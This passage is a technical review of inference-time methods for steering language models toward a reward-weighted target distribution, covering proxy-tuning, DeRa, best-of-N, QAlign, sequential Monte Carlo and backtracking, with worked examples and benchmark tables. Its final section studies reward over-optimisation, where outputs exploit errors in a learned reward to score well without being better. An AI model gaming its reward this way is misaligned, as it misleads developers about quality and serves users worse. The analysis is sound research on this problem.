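Up-scaling requires one pass of the large model and two of the small one for every token. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this takes only slightly longer than running the large model alone when the size difference is great enough. The difference was too small with Llama-2, where the 70B chat model produced 9.3 tokens per second and the up-scaled combination about 6, because a 7B model is only about three times as fast as a 70B one.

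Adapting speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a large one to check, recovers the lost speed. The small tuned model drafts a block of tokens. The two reference models then process the whole block in one pass each, because a transformer can compute the probabilities at every position of an existing text at once. The program uses the three models' probabilities to sample from the EFT distribution at each position. It keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from the sampled one and continues from there. The final text is the same as without drafting.

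| Tokens per block | No drafting | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, HH | 6.0 | 9.2 | 12.5 | 13.8 | 12.1 |
| Tokens per second, ELI5 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 14.2 |

Drafting works well because the small tuned model and the up-scaled combination agree on most tokens. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, the large reference substantially changed the probabilities only at the number of calories and very few other tokens. Blocks of 16 were slower than blocks of 8, presumably because more of each block was discarded after a disagreement. The best speeds are higher than the 70B chat model's 9.3 tokens per second, but that model ran without drafting, which would speed it up too.

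### Proxy-tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, reached the same formula as EFT without the theory of rewards. They started from DExperts, a 2021 method for steering text away from toxicity or towards a given sentiment. DExperts adds the logits of an "expert" model to those of the model it steers and subtracts the logits of an "anti-expert". In proxy-tuning, the expert is a small tuned model and the anti-expert is the same model before tuning. The aim is to adapt a large model whose weights are private, using only its output probabilities.

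The table gives the results of proxy-tuning on standard benchmarks for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, with rewards from 7-billion-parameter models. The tuned model is Llama-2-chat in the first five rows, the Python version of CodeLlama in the next two, and a model trained with supervision on the task itself in the last two.

| Test | 7B tuned | 70B pre-trained | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
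| AlpacaFarm, open-ended instructions (win rate) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM, arithmetic word problems (% correct) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen (% toxic, lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (% correct) | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended (% true and informative) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| CodexEval, Python functions (% solved in 10 tries) | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
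| DS-1000, data science code (% solved in 10 tries) | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| TriviaQA (% correct) | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| GSM, after training on GSM (% correct) | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |

Their headline result is that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the pre-trained and chat versions of the 70B model, averaged over the first five rows, and 91% for the 13B model. This measure is generous because pre-trained models do badly on these tests by not answering the question, and the 7B chat model alone would close about 76% of the same gap. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, which starts from the small tuned model, proxy-tuning recovered about 70% of the improvement on AlpacaFarm, 31% on GSM and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. The large reference helped in all three cases, but for arithmetic, proxy-tuning missed most of the benefit of tuning the 70B model directly.

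Results on code were weaker. With the 13B reference, the combination did worse than the 7B code model alone on both tests, and with the 70B reference it did worse on one. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that more general pre-training adds little once a small model has had extensive training in a specialised field. In that case, a developer would do better to use the small model alone.

On open-ended TruthfulQA, which asks questions based on common misconceptions, the proxy-tuned model was truthful 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the 70B chat model, but was slightly less informative. The team's explanation is that changing a model's weights can damage its knowledge, whereas changing its outputs leaves the knowledge intact. Style may also explain part of the difference, because a model that disputes more premises will do well on a test full of false ones. In the 13B model's answers,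 the words that proxy-tuning had made more likely included the openings of phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth".

In arithmetic solutions, proxy-tuning raised probabilities by an average of 0.131 on the left-hand side of an equation, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right, where it gives the result. This fits the conclusion from EFT that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model responds and adds little knowledge.

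The reward can also make very unlikely tokens common. The GSM training solutions end with four hash signs and the answer, a format that the large reference was unlikely to use by default. More than 99.7% of the proxy-tuned solutions used it. A log-ratio has no upper limit, so a strong enough reward can overcome a low reference probability, as long as the small model's tuning covered the behaviour.

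The team's last experiment used GPT-3.5, whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021. OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens, so they used multiple-choice questions about recent news and adjusted the probabilities of the four answer letters. They trained the small expert on articles retrieved for those same questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the expert scored only 37.2% by itself. The gain is statistically significant, but it is small given how closely the expert's training matched the test.

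### Weighting the implicit reward

EFT uses the implicit reward at full strength. Multiplying it by a number λ before adding it gives:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_ft(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^λ

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where the reference is the tuned model's own. If the tuned model is the exact solution for some reward r and penalty β, the ratio of its probabilities to the reference's is exp(r/β)/Z. Raising this ratio to the power λ gives exp(λr/β) times a constant, which is the factor for a penalty of β/λ. Weighting the implicit reward by λ is therefore equivalent to retraining with a penalty of β/λ.

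In the running example, applying λ = 2 to the tuned model for β = 1 gives 0.072, 0.268 and 0.660, the target distribution for β = 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the result is 0.439, 0.362 and 0.199, the target for β = 2.

The method, called DeRa, applies this one token at a time by taking the softmax of λ · h_ft + (1 − λ) · h_ref, where h_ft and h_ref are the logits of the tuned and reference models. Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model and λ = 1 gives the tuned model. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond the tuned model. Developers normally choose β by training several models with different penalties, but DeRa lets them try many values after training only one.

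Liu, Guo and colleagues tested the equivalence by comparing DeRa with models retrained at other KL penalties. In a toy task, the reward was 0 for summaries between 40 and 50 tokens long and −1 for all others. DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards at each value of λ and produced similar length distributions. They then trained a summarisation model on human preferences with β = 0.1 and compared DeRa with retraining at penalties from 0.2 to 0.01, using Google's PaLM 2 to judge responses to 1,000 posts. The two methods had similar win rates at every penalty, and both showed that β = 0.1 had been too strong. For a model trained with DPO on the same task, DeRa indicated that the penalty had been too weak.

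DeRa matched the retrained models less well on a more direct measure, the share of human-labelled pairs in which a model gives the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token. The gap widened as λ increased, and the researchers acknowledge that the approximation fails when λ is above 1.

At high values of λ, the text becomes garbled. One experiment used a PaLM 2 model trained to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. For a debate about student loans, the model at λ = 0.011 added an argument about low-income borrowers. At λ = 2 it rewrote the arguments faithfully. At λ = 5 it copied them word for word, with stray characters in between. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, showed a similar pattern when asked how to make a fake credit card. The reference model's answer gave instructions, the tuned model's answer at λ = 1 was a warning against it, and at λ = 10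 some words in the warning ran together.

The copying and the stray characters probably have different causes. Copying is a good way to avoid adding content, so a model that had actually been trained with a very small β might do it too. Stray characters are more likely to come from errors in the log-ratio. If the log-ratio for a token is too high by 1, the error multiplies the token's odds by 2.7 at λ = 1 and by 148 at λ = 5.

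DeRa is therefore most reliable for weakening a reward or strengthening it slightly. For Zephyr-7B, scores on MT-Bench, a test of general chat ability, stayed near their peak when λ fell to 0.5. A model retrained with the corresponding penalty, 0.2 instead of 0.1, scored 7.23 out of 10, compared with 7.37 for the original. It did better than the original on mathematics problems, where alignment training tends to harm performance. Retraining at the chosen value avoids running two models for every token. Averaging the two models' weights would too, but gave worse results.

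Liu, Han and colleagues varied the same weight from 0.2 to 2 in proxy-tuning, with a 13B model as the reference. Truthfulness on TruthfulQA kept rising with the weight, but informativeness peaked at 0.4, probably because a stronger reward made the model decline more questions.

### Training a reward for reuse

Developers often replace their pre-trained models, and they normally have to repeat the fine-tuning each time. EFT avoids this but requires running two old models alongside the new one. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) replaces the two old models with one network trained to represent the log-ratio directly.

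The reward network starts as a copy of the pre-trained model, and its output for each token in the vocabulary serves as a reward. The combined model adds these rewards to the frozen pre-trained model's log-probabilities and normalises the result to get its predictions. Training adjusts only the reward network, using the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the combined predictions. To move to another pre-trained model, the developer adds the same rewards to that model's log-probabilities.

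The team trained rewards on Tulu v2, a large set of example instructions and responses, using small models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. They then applied each reward to larger or newer models, for instance from Qwen2 with half a billion parameters to several sizes of Qwen2.5. On arithmetic problems and a test of following instructions, the results were comparable to EFT's. The method was also faster:

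| Milliseconds per token | New model alone | EFT | Portable Reward Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B reward on Llama-2 13B | 26.0 | 39.8 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3.2 1B reward on Llama-3 8B | 17.1 | 24.4 | 22.7 |

The saving was large in the first case and modest in the second. Training is somewhat slower than ordinary fine-tuning, by about 30% for one image classifier, because the frozen model has to run as well. Someone also has to train the reward in this form from the start, whereas EFT works with any tuned model that a developer releases with its reference.

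Chijiwa and colleagues also prove that if the KL divergence from the old reference to the new one is at most ε, the divergence between the two resulting models is at most of order √ε. The proof assumes a limit on the factor by which the reward, after normalisation, raises any token's probability. The guarantee is reassuring for small updates but weak in the cases where people most want to use the method, because a much better reference is usually quite different from the old one, and a reward that enforces a new format, like the four hash signs, raises some probabilities by a very large factor.

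Transfer also requires the small model to have learned something useful in training. Applying a reward trained on the 1-billion-parameter Falcon3 model to the 7- and 10-billion-parameter versions gave lower HumanEval scores than using those larger pre-trained models alone. The small model had barely improved at programming during training, so its reward added mostly noise. All of these rewards were trained on supervised examples, and the paper does not test rewards trained on human comparisons.

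### Models with different tokenisers

All of these methods add numbers token by token, so the models must share a vocabulary. Models of different sizes from the same family usually do, but models from different developers usually don't. A developer may also change the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) from one generation to the next, as Meta did between Llama-2 and Llama-3. Portable Reward Tuning has the same restriction. Proxy-tuning GPT-3.5 with a reward from Llama-2 was possible only because the answers were single letters, which both vocabularies contain.

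The restriction comes from sampling one token at a time. The formula for whole responses uses only each model's probability of the finished text, so the models can tokenize it differently. A developer could generate complete responses with one model and score them with the log-ratio from another model family.

The program can combine the models during generation by converting their predictions into a common unit, the byte. Computers store all text as bytes, each with one of 256 values, and an unaccented English letter takes one byte. Suppose a model gives the next token a probability of 0.5 for "Paris", 0.2 for "Parma" and 0.3 for "Beijing". The next byte is then "P" with probability 0.7 and "B" with probability 0.3. After the bytes "Par", the probability of "i" is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. Another model might build "Paris" from the tokens "Par" and "is", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. If these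 are the only tokens that fit, it gives "P" a probability of 0.6 and, after "Par", gives "i" a probability of 0.9. Both models now predict the next byte, so the program can add and subtract their log-probabilities as before, over 256 possible bytes instead of a whole vocabulary.

The conversion is harder when a text can end in the middle of a token. After the bytes "the", a model may have finished the token "the" or be partway through "then" or "there". The program must track every tokenisation that fits the bytes so far and add up their probabilities. It also has to choose several bytes for each token it would otherwise have chosen. It normalises after every byte instead of every token, so even with a shared vocabulary its distribution can differ from ordinary EFT's.

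## Ways to draw samples from the target distribution

EFT rescales its probabilities after every token, but the formula for the target distribution rescales only once, over all possible whole responses. The two therefore generally give different distributions. Sampling from the target one token at a time requires accounting for what each token is likely to lead to. The alternative is to generate whole responses and then select or revise them.

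### The exact next-token rule

The probability that a target response begins with a given text is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that begin that way. This sum equals the reference probability of the text, times the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the reference might complete it, divided by Z. The value V that helped to interpret token scores earlier is β times the log of that average, and researchers often call it the soft value. Dividing the probability of the text with one more token by the probability without it gives the exact rule:

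π*(token | text so far) = π_ref(token | text so far) · exp(V(after)/β) / exp(V(before)/β)

In the running example at β = 1, with A as "No", B as "Yes, usually" and C as "Yes, always", the average of exp(r) is 1 after "No" and 3.886 after "Yes". Multiplying these averages by the reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.6 and 1.554. Dividing each by their sum, 2.154, gives target probabilities of 0.279 for "No" and 0.721 for "Yes".

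The soft value is hard to compute because it averages over every possible completion. A program can estimate it by sampling several completions from the reference model and scoring them. But with 20 completions for each of 50,000 candidate tokens, choosing one token takes a million generations. The estimate is also poor when a few good completions dominate the average. Suppose one completion in a thousand has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. At β = 0.1, the good completions account for 96% of the average, but a sample of 20 contains none of them 98% of the time.

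Rohatgi and colleagues describe the usual shortcut of training a network to predict exp(r/β) from a partial response, using completions from the reference model as training data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the predictions would converge to the exact values. In practice they contain errors, which can build up over a long response.

### The error in normalising every token

In EFT, the reward is the log-ratio between two small models. At each step, EFT adds only the next token's share of that log-ratio and leaves out the soft value of what might follow. Suppose a large reference model begins with token a or b, each with probability 0.5. It then continues with c or d, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 after a, and 0.5 each after b. The ratio of the small tuned model's probability to the small reference model's is 0.2 for c after a, 1.8 for d after a, and 1 everywhere else.

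| Response | Large reference | Ratio | Product | Target | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.132 | 0.25 |
| a, d | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 0.132 | 0.25 |
| b, c | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.368 | 0.25 |
| b, d | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.368 | 0.25 |

The products add up to 0.68, so 26% of samples from the target distribution start with `a`. With token-by-token sampling, 50% do, because both first tokens have a ratio of 1. The target distribution gives `a` a lower probability because the large reference usually continues `a` with `c`, which tuning made much less likely. The token-by-token program uses the ratios for `c` and `d` only after it has chosen `a`, when it can only rescale their products from 0.18 each to 0.5 each.

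Token-by-token sampling leaves out the average ratio over the large reference's continuations, which is 0.36 after a and 1 after b. With the small reference, this average would always be 1, as Z is for any implicit reward applied to its own reference, and token-by-token sampling would be exact. The error comes from changing the reference, and it is largest where the new reference often produces continuations that tuning made less likely. DeRa, which reweights a model's own implicit reward, has a similar error at any weight other than 0 or 1.

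The error can grow with length. If one response passes through ten points like the one after a and another passes through none, the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's is about 27,000 times what it is under the target. The EFT results in the previous section came from token-by-token sampling, so they include any error of this kind.

### Rejection sampling

In rejection sampling, the program draws a whole response from the reference model, computes its reward r, and keeps the response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. Otherwise, it draws another.

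In the running example at β = 1, the program keeps A, B and C with probabilities 0.135, 0.368 and 1, and its overall acceptance rate is 0.29. These three probabilities are those of the optimality event in the Bayesian reading, so the responses that the program keeps follow the target distribution exactly, without the program having to compute Z.

The average number of draws is one divided by the acceptance rate, or 3.4 here. This equals the largest ratio of a response's target probability to its reference probability, which Rohatgi and colleagues call the sequence-level coverage coefficient. In the example, C has the largest ratio, 0.343/0.1. The average rises to 6.6 draws at β = 0.5 and approaches 10 as β goes to zero, because C makes up a tenth of the reference's responses. If the best response made up only a millionth of them, the limit would be a million draws.

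Rejection sampling needs, on average, at least e raised to the KL divergence of the target from the reference draws per response, because the largest log-ratio can't be smaller than the average one. At 10 nats, the level that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for, that is at least 22,000 draws.

A learned reward also has no obvious maximum. If the developer sets r_max too high by 1 at β = 0.1, the program needs 22,000 times as many draws. If r_max is too low, the program keeps every response whose reward exceeds it with probability 1, and the best responses appear too rarely. In the running example at β = 1, setting r_max to 1 reduces C's share from 0.34 to 0.16.

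If the program had the soft values, it could apply rejection sampling to each token instead of to the whole response. Suppose the target doubles the probability of every token in a 100-token response. The whole response becomes 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely, so sampling whole responses would take at least 10³⁰ draws. Sampling token by token would take about two draws per token, or 200 in all.

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this procedure with estimated soft values. For rewards between −R and R, its bounds on both the sampling error and the number of draws per step contain the factor e^(2R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is nearly 500 million. These bounds describe the worst case, but they show why a small β is difficult for this method.

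Using the same maximum for every partial response accounts for much of the computation, because most partial responses have no chance of reaching it. Madhow and colleagues instead train a network to predict a suitable maximum for each partial response, and let the developer accept some error in exchange for fewer draws. They tested this on LLaDA, a language model that refines its text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. On a fixed prompt, the method achieved about the same alignment as best-of-N with 20–40% fewer queries to the model.

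### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws a fixed number of responses, N, from the reference and returns the one with the highest reward. In the running example with N = 4, it returns A only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. It returns B with probability 0.53 and C with probability 0.34. The average reward is 1.21, and the KL divergence from the reference is 0.52 nats.

The exact target distribution with the same KL divergence has β ≈ 0.76 and an average reward of about 1.26. It gives B a probability of 0.36 and C a probability of 0.45. Best-of-4 has a lower average reward because it uses only the order of the rewards. If C had a reward of 200, best-of-4 would still give the same probabilities, while the target would put almost all its probability on C.

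To find the KL divergence in general, let u be the share of the reference's responses that score no higher than a given response. If no two responses have the same reward and each is individually rare, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-N then multiplies a response's reference probability by N · u^(N−1), a formula that appears in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026). The KL divergence is the average log of this factor, which is log N plus N − 1 times the average of log u. For the highest of N evenly spread numbers, the average of log u is −1/N. The result is:

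KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

When responses can repeat, this formula is an upper bound. At N = 4 it gives 0.64, more than the 0.52 in the running example, where the four draws often include repeats. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, credit the bound to Beirami and colleagues, who assumed that every response has a different reward, and note that Mroueh later relaxed this assumption.

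The bound on best-of-N's KL divergence from the reference grows very slowly with N, so a large divergence requires many draws. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000. Best-of-N also can't make any response more than N times as likely as it is under the reference.

Best-of-N gives a large increase in reward for its divergence, though. If the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed, the square-root rule from earlier limits the average gain to √(2 · KL) standard deviations. The table compares this limit with the average gain from best-of-N.

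| N | KL (nats) | Gain from best-of-N (standard deviations) | Greatest gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 |

Best-of-N achieves between 91% and 95% of the greatest possible gain here. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) explains the resemblance differently. It shows that best-of-N approximates the target distribution for a particular β, under strong assumptions that include roughly normal rewards. By the paper's formula, this β is about 0.42 standard deviations of the reward at N = 100 and 0.27 at N = 10,000. Increasing N therefore changes which distribution best-of-N approximates, as reducing β would.

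### Soft best-of-N

In 2025, Verdun and colleagues proposed soft best-of-N, a variant that keeps β and N separate. It also draws N responses from the reference, but picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). As β approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-N. As N grows with β fixed, its distribution approaches the target.

With N = 4 and β = 1 in the running example, soft best-of-N returns A, B and C with probabilities of 0.38, 0.40 and 0.22. The target probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. C's probability is too low by 0.12 at N = 4 and by 0.006 at N = 100. For large N, the error is of order 1/N:

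π_N(y) ≈ π*(y) · [1 + (m − w(y))/N]

Here w(y) is the ratio of the response's target probability to its reference probability, and m is the average of w over responses drawn from the target. In the example, w is 3.43 for C and m is 1.78, so C's probability is too low by a fraction of about 1.65/N. The approximation holds only when N is much larger than the typical values of w. If the reference produces the best response once in a million samples, a thousand draws will almost never include it, however large its weight.

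The error pulls the distribution from soft best-of-N towards the reference. In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove that this distribution's KL divergence from the reference is at most the target's for any N. In the example, its divergence is 0.12 nats at N = 4, compared with 0.30 for the target. An earlier bound from Aminian and colleagues uses only N, β and the range of the rewards, and gives 1.05 nats in the same case.

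The N responses also provide an estimate of the divergence, the sum of λᵢ · log(N · λᵢ), where λᵢ is the probability that the program would pick response i. Phan and colleagues prove that the estimate's average is at least the true divergence of soft best-of-N and exceeds the target's divergence by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats. A developer can therefore check how far a given β would move the model without training anything, though a single estimate cannot exceed log N.

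### Revising a response

Soft best-of-N draws its responses independently, so a good first paragraph in one of them doesn't help the others. QAlign, a method by Faria and Smith, instead revises one response repeatedly. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves randomly from one response to another under rules that make it visit each in proportion to its target probability.

The program starts with a response from the reference and repeats three steps. It picks a position in the current response at random and keeps everything before that point. It then has the reference write a new continuation. Finally, it replaces the old response with the new one with this probability, or with certainty if the expression exceeds 1:

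exp((r_new − r_old)/β) · (old length / new length)

The reference probabilities don't appear because the proposal is sampled from the reference model, so likely responses are already proposed more often. The length ratio corrects for the chance of picking a given position, which depends on the response's length.

Suppose all responses in the running example have the same length and the program always rewrites from the beginning. At β = 1, it moves from B to A with probability 0.6 × 0.368, or 0.221, and from A to B with probability 0.3. If the program is at B with its target probability of 0.379 and at A with its target probability of 0.279, moves from B to A make up 0.379 × 0.221 of all steps, and moves from A to B make up 0.279 × 0.3. Both products are about 0.084, so the moves cancel and the proportions stay the same.

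QAlign needs only a reward and a reference model that can continue a given text, so it can work through an interface that hides the model's weights and probabilities. Each step keeps the beginning of the response and regenerates the rest, which is about half the response on average. QAlign converges to the target distribution from any starting point, but the convergence theorem doesn't give the number of steps required. If every step rewrote the whole response, QAlign would depend on coverage much as rejection sampling does. Keeping the beginning lets it build on earlier improvements, although changing an early token requires discarding everything after it.

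For questions with definite answers, the QAlign experiments took the most common answer in the chain as the final answer. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model trained for the task, accuracy was higher than with a single response, in relative terms by 35% on the GSM8K arithmetic problems and by 98% on a variant called GSM-Symbolic. With a more general reward and a supervised model from the Tülu 3 family, average accuracy over five tests rose by 57%.

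Part of that improvement comes from combining many answers, so majority voting is a fairer comparison. Faria and Smith report that, with the same computation, QAlign also did better than ordinary majority voting, voting with the DPO-trained version of the model, and weighted majority voting. Weighted voting gives independent responses the same weights as soft best-of-N and adds up the weights behind each answer. With unlimited computation, it would reach the same decisions as QAlign, but it can't concentrate its draws on promising beginnings. Longer runs bring QAlign closer to one fixed target, whereas a larger N moves best-of-N further from the reference, which matters when the reward is faulty.

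### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo generates K responses in parallel. At each step, it extends every partial response by one token, gives each a weight, and then draws K partial responses from these with probability proportional to their weights. It may copy a high-weight response several times and drop a low-weight one.

This procedure can correct the error in the two-token example. Of 100 partial responses, about 50 begin with a. The sum that EFT divides by when it chooses the second token is 0.36 for a response that begins with a and 1 for one that begins with b. With these sums as weights, the responses that begin with a have a total weight of 18 and the others have 50. Drawing 100 responses in proportion to these weights gives about 26 that begin with a, which matches the target distribution.

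The correction works less well when problems with an opening show up only much later. By then, most of the surviving texts may be copies that share that opening, leaving the program few alternatives. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) addresses this with twist functions, which are learned estimates of how well a partial response will turn out. The ideal twist function is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's completions, which also appears in the exact next-token rule. With perfect twist functions, the program could follow that rule and would need only one partial response.

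With imperfect twist functions, the weights compensate for the errors, and the results approach the target distribution as the number of parallel samples, K, grows. This takes K times as much compute as ordinary generation, plus the compute to train and run the twist functions. Madhow and colleagues point out that the existing theoretical guarantees for sequential Monte Carlo require K to become very large, so they offer limited assurance for the values of K a developer could practically use.

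Sequential Monte Carlo can also measure how closely other methods match the target. Rearranging the earlier shortfall formula gives KL(π‖π*) = log Z − J(π)/β, so a developer who knows log Z can compute how far a tuned model is from its target. The 2024 paper provides lower and upper bounds on log Z and uses them to measure the KL divergence in both directions. Its new upper bound requires an exact sample from the target, which is available only in some cases, such as when rejection sampling is practical.

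### Backtracking from mistakes

Rohatgi and colleagues examined how errors in estimated soft values affect token-by-token sampling. In one of their examples, the reference model chooses each letter of a string with equal probability from a, b and c, and the target gives equal probability to every string without a c. The value estimates are too high by a factor of 1 + ε when the last letter is a, and correct otherwise.

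At ε = 0.1, no estimate is wrong by more than 10%, and the program chooses the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of 100 letters, this adds about 2.4 a's to an expected 50, which is half a standard deviation and hard to notice. In a string of 10,000 letters, it adds 238, nearly five standard deviations, so the strings the program produces hardly overlap with typical target strings.

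The errors don't build up in this way if the estimates are exact soft values for some other reward. EFT's ratios meet that condition when the reference is the small model, because the average ratio is then always 1. They generally don't meet it when the reference is a larger model.

The proposed remedy, VGB, lets the program delete tokens. Half the time, the program leaves the text unchanged, which the proof requires. Otherwise, it either adds a token or removes the last one, choosing at random according to weights. The weight for adding a token is the token's reference probability times the estimated average of exp(r/β) after it. The weight for removing the last token is the estimated average of exp(r/β) for the current text.

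Suppose that in the running example at β = 1, the estimate after "Yes" is 50% too high, at 5.83 instead of 3.89. Ordinary token-by-token sampling would choose "Yes" 80% of the time instead of 72%. VGB also adds "Yes" too often, but it then compares 5.83 for going back with a total of 3.89 for going on, so when it moves from "Yes", it deletes it 60% of the time instead of the 50% a correct estimate would give. Over a long run, the two effects cancel exactly, and the program spends time at "No", "Yes, usually" and "Yes, always" in the proportions 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739, which are the weights of A, B and C in the target distribution.

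This works because the proportions for finished responses depend only on the final rewards, which must be exact. Errors in the intermediate estimates affect how long the program takes. If every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value, the number of steps needed to get close to the target grows roughly as the square of the response's length. The program may also stop at an unfinished response and have to start again. These restarts raise the total to roughly the cube of the length, although a modified version reduces it to the square. For 200 tokens, the square is 40,000 steps and the cube is 8 million, before constant factors. Both are far more than the 200 steps of ordinary generation, but rejection sampling can take a number of draws that grows exponentially with length.

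The guarantee is much weaker if the estimates are accurate only on average. With 200 tokens and an average error factor of 1.5, it ensures that VGB's probability is at most 216,000 times too low for 90% of the target's responses. The number of steps then grows as the fifth power of the length.

The experiments used rewards that only distinguished valid outputs from invalid ones. In one, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the target's distribution of lengths better than token-by-token sampling did, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2, but was no better at matching the types of data in the test cases. To save time, the team stopped each run at the first finished response, which they acknowledge can bias the results. It is still unknown whether backtracking is worth the extra computation when the reward is learned from human comparisons.

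### Comparing best-of-N, PPO and GRPO with the limit

Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N came close to the theoretical limit in a comparison covering summarisation and safety. For summarisation, they used the Reddit TL;DR dataset, with a supervised version of Pythia-1B as the reference model and a reward model of the same size. For safety, they used BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, with a supervised version of Zephyr-7B as the reference model and a reward model trained on human safety preferences. They varied N from 1 to 10,000 and tried PPO and GRPO with 13 settings each on safety and 15 each on summarisation.

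| Largest reward gain | BeaverTails (7B) | TL;DR (1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| Best GRPO run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| Best PPO run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

GRPO reached 77% of the limit on the safety task and 73% on summarisation, while PPO reached 75% and 55%. The two best PPO runs on summarisation were so noisy that the team plotted a third instead, with a gain of 0.187. PPO was also very sensitive to its settings. Its gains ranged from 0.92 to 2.08 on the safety task, and three of the summarisation runs barely improved on the reference. Best-of-N stayed on or near the limit throughout the range, which fits the calculation for normally distributed rewards.

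At the highest KL divergences, best-of-N agrees with the limit partly because of how the team estimated the limit. They used 10,000 reference responses per prompt and estimated the limit's reward as a weighted average of the rewards in that sample, so the estimate can't exceed the highest reward among 10,000 responses, which is also what best-of-10,000 returns. Their formula for the KL divergence is algebraically the same as the estimate that Phan and colleagues study, so it can't exceed log 10,000, or 9.21 nats, and the BeaverTails curve ends at 9.14. The true limit may be higher there. At lower divergences, where 1,000 and 10,000 samples gave nearly the same curve, the agreement is better evidence. PPO and GRPO would fall further short if the true limit were higher.

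The comparison also measures reward at a given divergence and ignores computation. Best-of-10,000 generates and scores 10,000 responses per prompt, while a model trained with PPO generates one. Aminian and colleagues cite several projects that train a model to imitate the output of best-of-N, which moves most of the computation into training. The two reference models in the experiment were also small by current standards, and the experiment scored each method with the same learned reward that the method was designed to maximise.

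## Errors in the reward and how tightly to hold to the reference

Developers optimise a learned (proxy) reward because they can't measure the true one on every response. If the two differ, more training or a larger N can make responses worse. As the model moves away from the reference, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the true reward rises and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and Lambert describes it in his course on RLHF as the recurring pattern in training runs. The responses that exploit a reward model are often long and confident without being more helpful.

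### How a reward error enters the target distribution

Suppose the prompt in the running example has a fourth possible response, D, which the reference produces with probability 0.001, reducing A's probability to 0.599. D's true reward is 0, the same as A's, but the reward model gives it 3. The rewards for A, B and C are correct.

| β | KL from the reference | Probability of D | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
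|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.009 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.046 | 1.65 | 1.51 |
| 0.25 | 3.05 | 0.341 | 2.30 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 6.86 | 0.995 | 3.00 | 0.01 |

The true reward peaks at about 1.60, near β = 0.38. At β = 0.1 the model is worse than the reference it started from, although it has reached its target exactly.

The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, so the exponential in the target distribution splits into two factors:

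π*_proxy(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r_true(y)/β) · exp(error(y)/β)

The first two factors give the target for the true reward. The third multiplies D's weight by 20 at β = 1, by about 400 at β = 0.5 and by 10¹³ at β = 0.1. As with rewards, only differences between errors matter. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the third factor to derive an exact formula for the true reward lost by optimising a proxy, and conclude that the loss grows as β falls.

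That conclusion holds for D but not for every error. Suppose D does not exist and the reward model's only error is a reward of 1.5 for C instead of 2. The loss relative to the target for the correct rewards is 0.15 at β = 1, 0.30 at β = 0.5 and 0.02 at β = 0.1. C still has the highest reward, so both targets concentrate on it as β shrinks. A very small β is dangerous when an error changes which response ranks first.

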